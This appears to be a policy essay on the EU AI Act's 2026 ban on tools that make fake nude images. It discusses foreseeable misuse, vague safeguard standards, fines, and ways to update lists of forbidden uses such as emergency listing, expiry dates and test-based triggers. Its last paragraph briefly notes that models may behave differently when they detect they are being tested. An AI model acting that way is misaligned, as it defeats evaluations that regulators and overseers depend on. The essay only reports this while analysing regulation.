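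This was very fast for the EU, partly through luck. The revision was already under way, and legislators had to finish it before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes postponing those rules as having the "utmost priority". Because the ban was part of the same package, it was also delayed in late April by the unrelated dispute about machinery. Without the package, the Commission would have had to draft a separate proposal and find time for it, although a bill with a single ban would surely have taken less time than the original Act.

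The Grok scandal mattered as much as the timetable. It had many identifiable victims, some of them children, and a famous company was responsible. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* says the ban came "in the wake of the Grok scandal". Therapy chatbots had no scandal of this size in Europe, and no pending bill to which a new rule could be added.

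Counting from January 2026 also understates how long the procedure took. The Commission's data, which ended in May 2025, already included incidents of this kind, and the ban applied 18 months later. Counted from 2019, the procedure took about seven years. Public pressure seems to have worked faster on the product that caused the scandal. While regulators in several countries were still investigating, Grok's operators said they had banned deepfakes of real people, according to IAPP.

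### How the ban covers general-purpose systems

A ban based only on intended purpose would cover an app sold for undressing people in photographs, but not a general-purpose image generator that can make the same images, because the generator's developer does not intend that use.

The amended text, in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, therefore also prohibits selling a system when it is reasonably foreseeable that the system will produce the forbidden images repeatedly and without significant technical modification. This ban applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

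A developer breaks the ban if it releases a model that has no filter and will undress anyone in a photograph on request, even if it advertises the model for designing furniture. If the model has a good filter and someone retrains the model to get around it, the developer probably hasn't broken the ban, but anyone who uses the retrained model to make the images has. Someone who uses the unfiltered model only to design furniture doesn't break the ban, because it applies to users only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

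Unlike the original eight bans, the new ones make developers liable for foreseeable misuse as well as for the purpose they intended, as the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* points out.

The wording also reduces the need for later amendments, because legislators put what Kaplow calls a standard inside a rule. According to the law's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. As filters improve, developers will have to improve theirs too, even if the list stays the same.

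### Is the wording too vague?

But developers can't be sure what such a standard requires. The article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while the explanatory text allows ones that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Neither phrase makes clear whether a filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts is good enough.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann raised this problem before legislators settled the text. They supported a ban but wanted the law to define clearly when an image tool falls under it. They argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a filter, so the law should punish only developers without adequate safeguards. They were particularly worried about developers of open-source models, who can't control what people do with a copy. The final text follows much of this advice. It protects a developer whose safeguards people can defeat only through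 significant technical changes, but it doesn't specify how big a significant change is.

A mistake could be expensive, because the AI Act's highest fines apply to this ban too. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000.

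Lawyers have some experience with words like these. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's terms "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and "state-of-the-art" with older principles of safety law. One requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British workplaces means an employer can stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Courts have applied that principle to factories for decades. They have much less experience with image filters, so the first few cases under the new ban will probably matter more than its exact wording.

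The same vagueness would cause more trouble in a longer list. Almost nobody wants to sell software that makes fake nude images of strangers, so a careful developer can block everything close to what is forbidden. A developer of hiring software can't do that, because the lawful and unlawful versions of its product may look much the same.

### Five ways to change a list

| List | Who decides | What leads to a change | How long it takes | Do entries expire? |
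|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans (Article 5) | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | A review or political pressure | About eight months for the 2026 revision, over three years for the original Act | No |
| EU high-risk uses (Annex III) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Evidence that a use is as risky as those listed | Preparation, then usually three to six months | No |
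| Model AI Law's negative list | China's national AI regulator | Periodic revision | No fixed interval | No, but permits do |
| China's investment list | The planning agency and the commerce ministry | Government policy on foreign investment | One to three years between recent editions | A new edition replaces the old one |
| GATS schedules, to withdraw a promise | The country, after negotiating compensation | The country's own wish | About seven months for the main American settlements on gambling | No |

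A list changes faster when fewer people have to agree. The regulator under the Model AI Law could in principle add a product within days, while withdrawing a trade promise may require agreements with several governments. But governments that can update a list quickly don't always do so. China published a new investment list every year from 2017 to 2021, then took three years to publish the next one, although the government wanted to keep shortening the list.

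Quick changes can also be unfair to companies. If the Chinese regulator listed a type of product overnight, a firm halfway through developing one could need a permit to continue. The EU's three-month objection period slows the response to an emergency, but it gives companies some warning.

The table doesn't show who can demand a decision. A company that applies for a permit under the Model AI Law is supposed to get an answer within a set number of days. Under the AI Act, people harmed by an unlisted use can answer a consultation or write to a member of the Parliament, but they can't make the Commission decide by a given date whether to list the use. A legislature that chose a list of forbidden uses could give the public a right to request an entry and get a reasoned answer within six months. It would need to guard against companies filing requests just to hurt their rivals, as drug companies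 have done with petitions to the FDA.

### Emergency listing

An emergency power would let officials add an entry immediately for a limited time while legislators decided whether to keep it, much as British ministers can temporarily ban a new drug. If the Commission had been able to do this within a month of the letter about Grok, a temporary ban would have started in early February 2026 instead of December.

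Some EU laws let urgent delegated acts take effect at once and allow the Parliament and the Council to object afterwards, but Article 97 of the AI Act doesn't. Adding this procedure would be fairly simple for Annex III but much harder for the bans. The EU's treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover is probably essential.

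Emergency changes to Annex III would have achieved very little in this case, because a high-risk listing doesn't take a product off the market and the duties that come with it don't start until December 2027.

Legislators also used the extra months to write exceptions. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, medical simulations made with the patient's consent, or edits that only change the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture. Officials drafting a text in a week might have overlooked some of these, and a hospital might then have had to switch off useful software. A temporary mistake would still do less damage than a permanent one, as long as the entry lapsed when legislators didn't confirm it.

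Emergency listing is therefore most useful when the harm is severe and officials can describe it narrowly. They could easily have described undressing people in photographs. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it would be much harder to describe, because the same product may help one user and harm another.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to review an entry. If nobody renews the entry, the use it covers becomes legal under a list of forbidden uses but illegal under a list of permitted ones. A busy legislature could therefore legalise something dangerous or shut down something useful without deciding to.

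The time limit also has to be long enough for evidence to accumulate. If the listings of high-risk uses in Annex III had come with a three-year limit from August 2024, they would have expired in August 2027, four months before the rules for those uses were due to begin.

Renewals also take work, since a list of 30 entries that each last three years would need about ten decisions a year. The Commission's first review took well over a year and added nothing to Annex III. With that workload, legislators would be tempted to renew everything automatically, as the AI Act does with the Commission's power to change the list. That power formally ends after five years but continues unless somebody objects, so the deadline may pass without discussion.

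Expiry dates seem most worthwhile for entries that officials add in a hurry or on weak evidence. For long-standing entries, requiring officials to publish their reasons for keeping them would give legislators much of the same information without the risk that an important entry lapses by accident.

### Triggers based on test results

A law could also make a restriction apply automatically when a system fails a test. This could be the quickest method, because nobody would need to vote or write a new entry.

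A limit on failures would suit the new ban quite well, because examiners can measure how often a filter fails. Suppose a regulator sends an image generator 1,000 forbidden requests a month and suspends it if more than five succeed. If the filter lets through one request in 1,000 at random, the chance of a suspension in any month is only about 0.06%. If it lets through one in 100, the chance is about 93%. The test would separate good filters from bad ones fairly reliably and give developers the numerical limit that the ban lacks.

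Choosing the allowed failure rate would still be a political decision. On a service that receives ten million requests for forbidden images, a filter that fails once in 1,000 lets 10,000 through. Failures also aren't random, because users share tricks for getting around filters. One new trick could work every time for everyone who knows it, even if the system passed its test the week before. The regulator would have to keep adding tricks to the test, so the test would need updating instead of the list.

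The examiners also need legal protection, because an official who tests whether a system will make child sexual abuse material may create some. The new ban allows such testing only where national law provides a defence for it.

Capability tests are harder to use as triggers than safeguard tests, because developers may avoid running them and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Both kinds of test cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. For example, a test could have triggered the suspension of the next image generator that undressed people, but nobody would have written that test in 2018.
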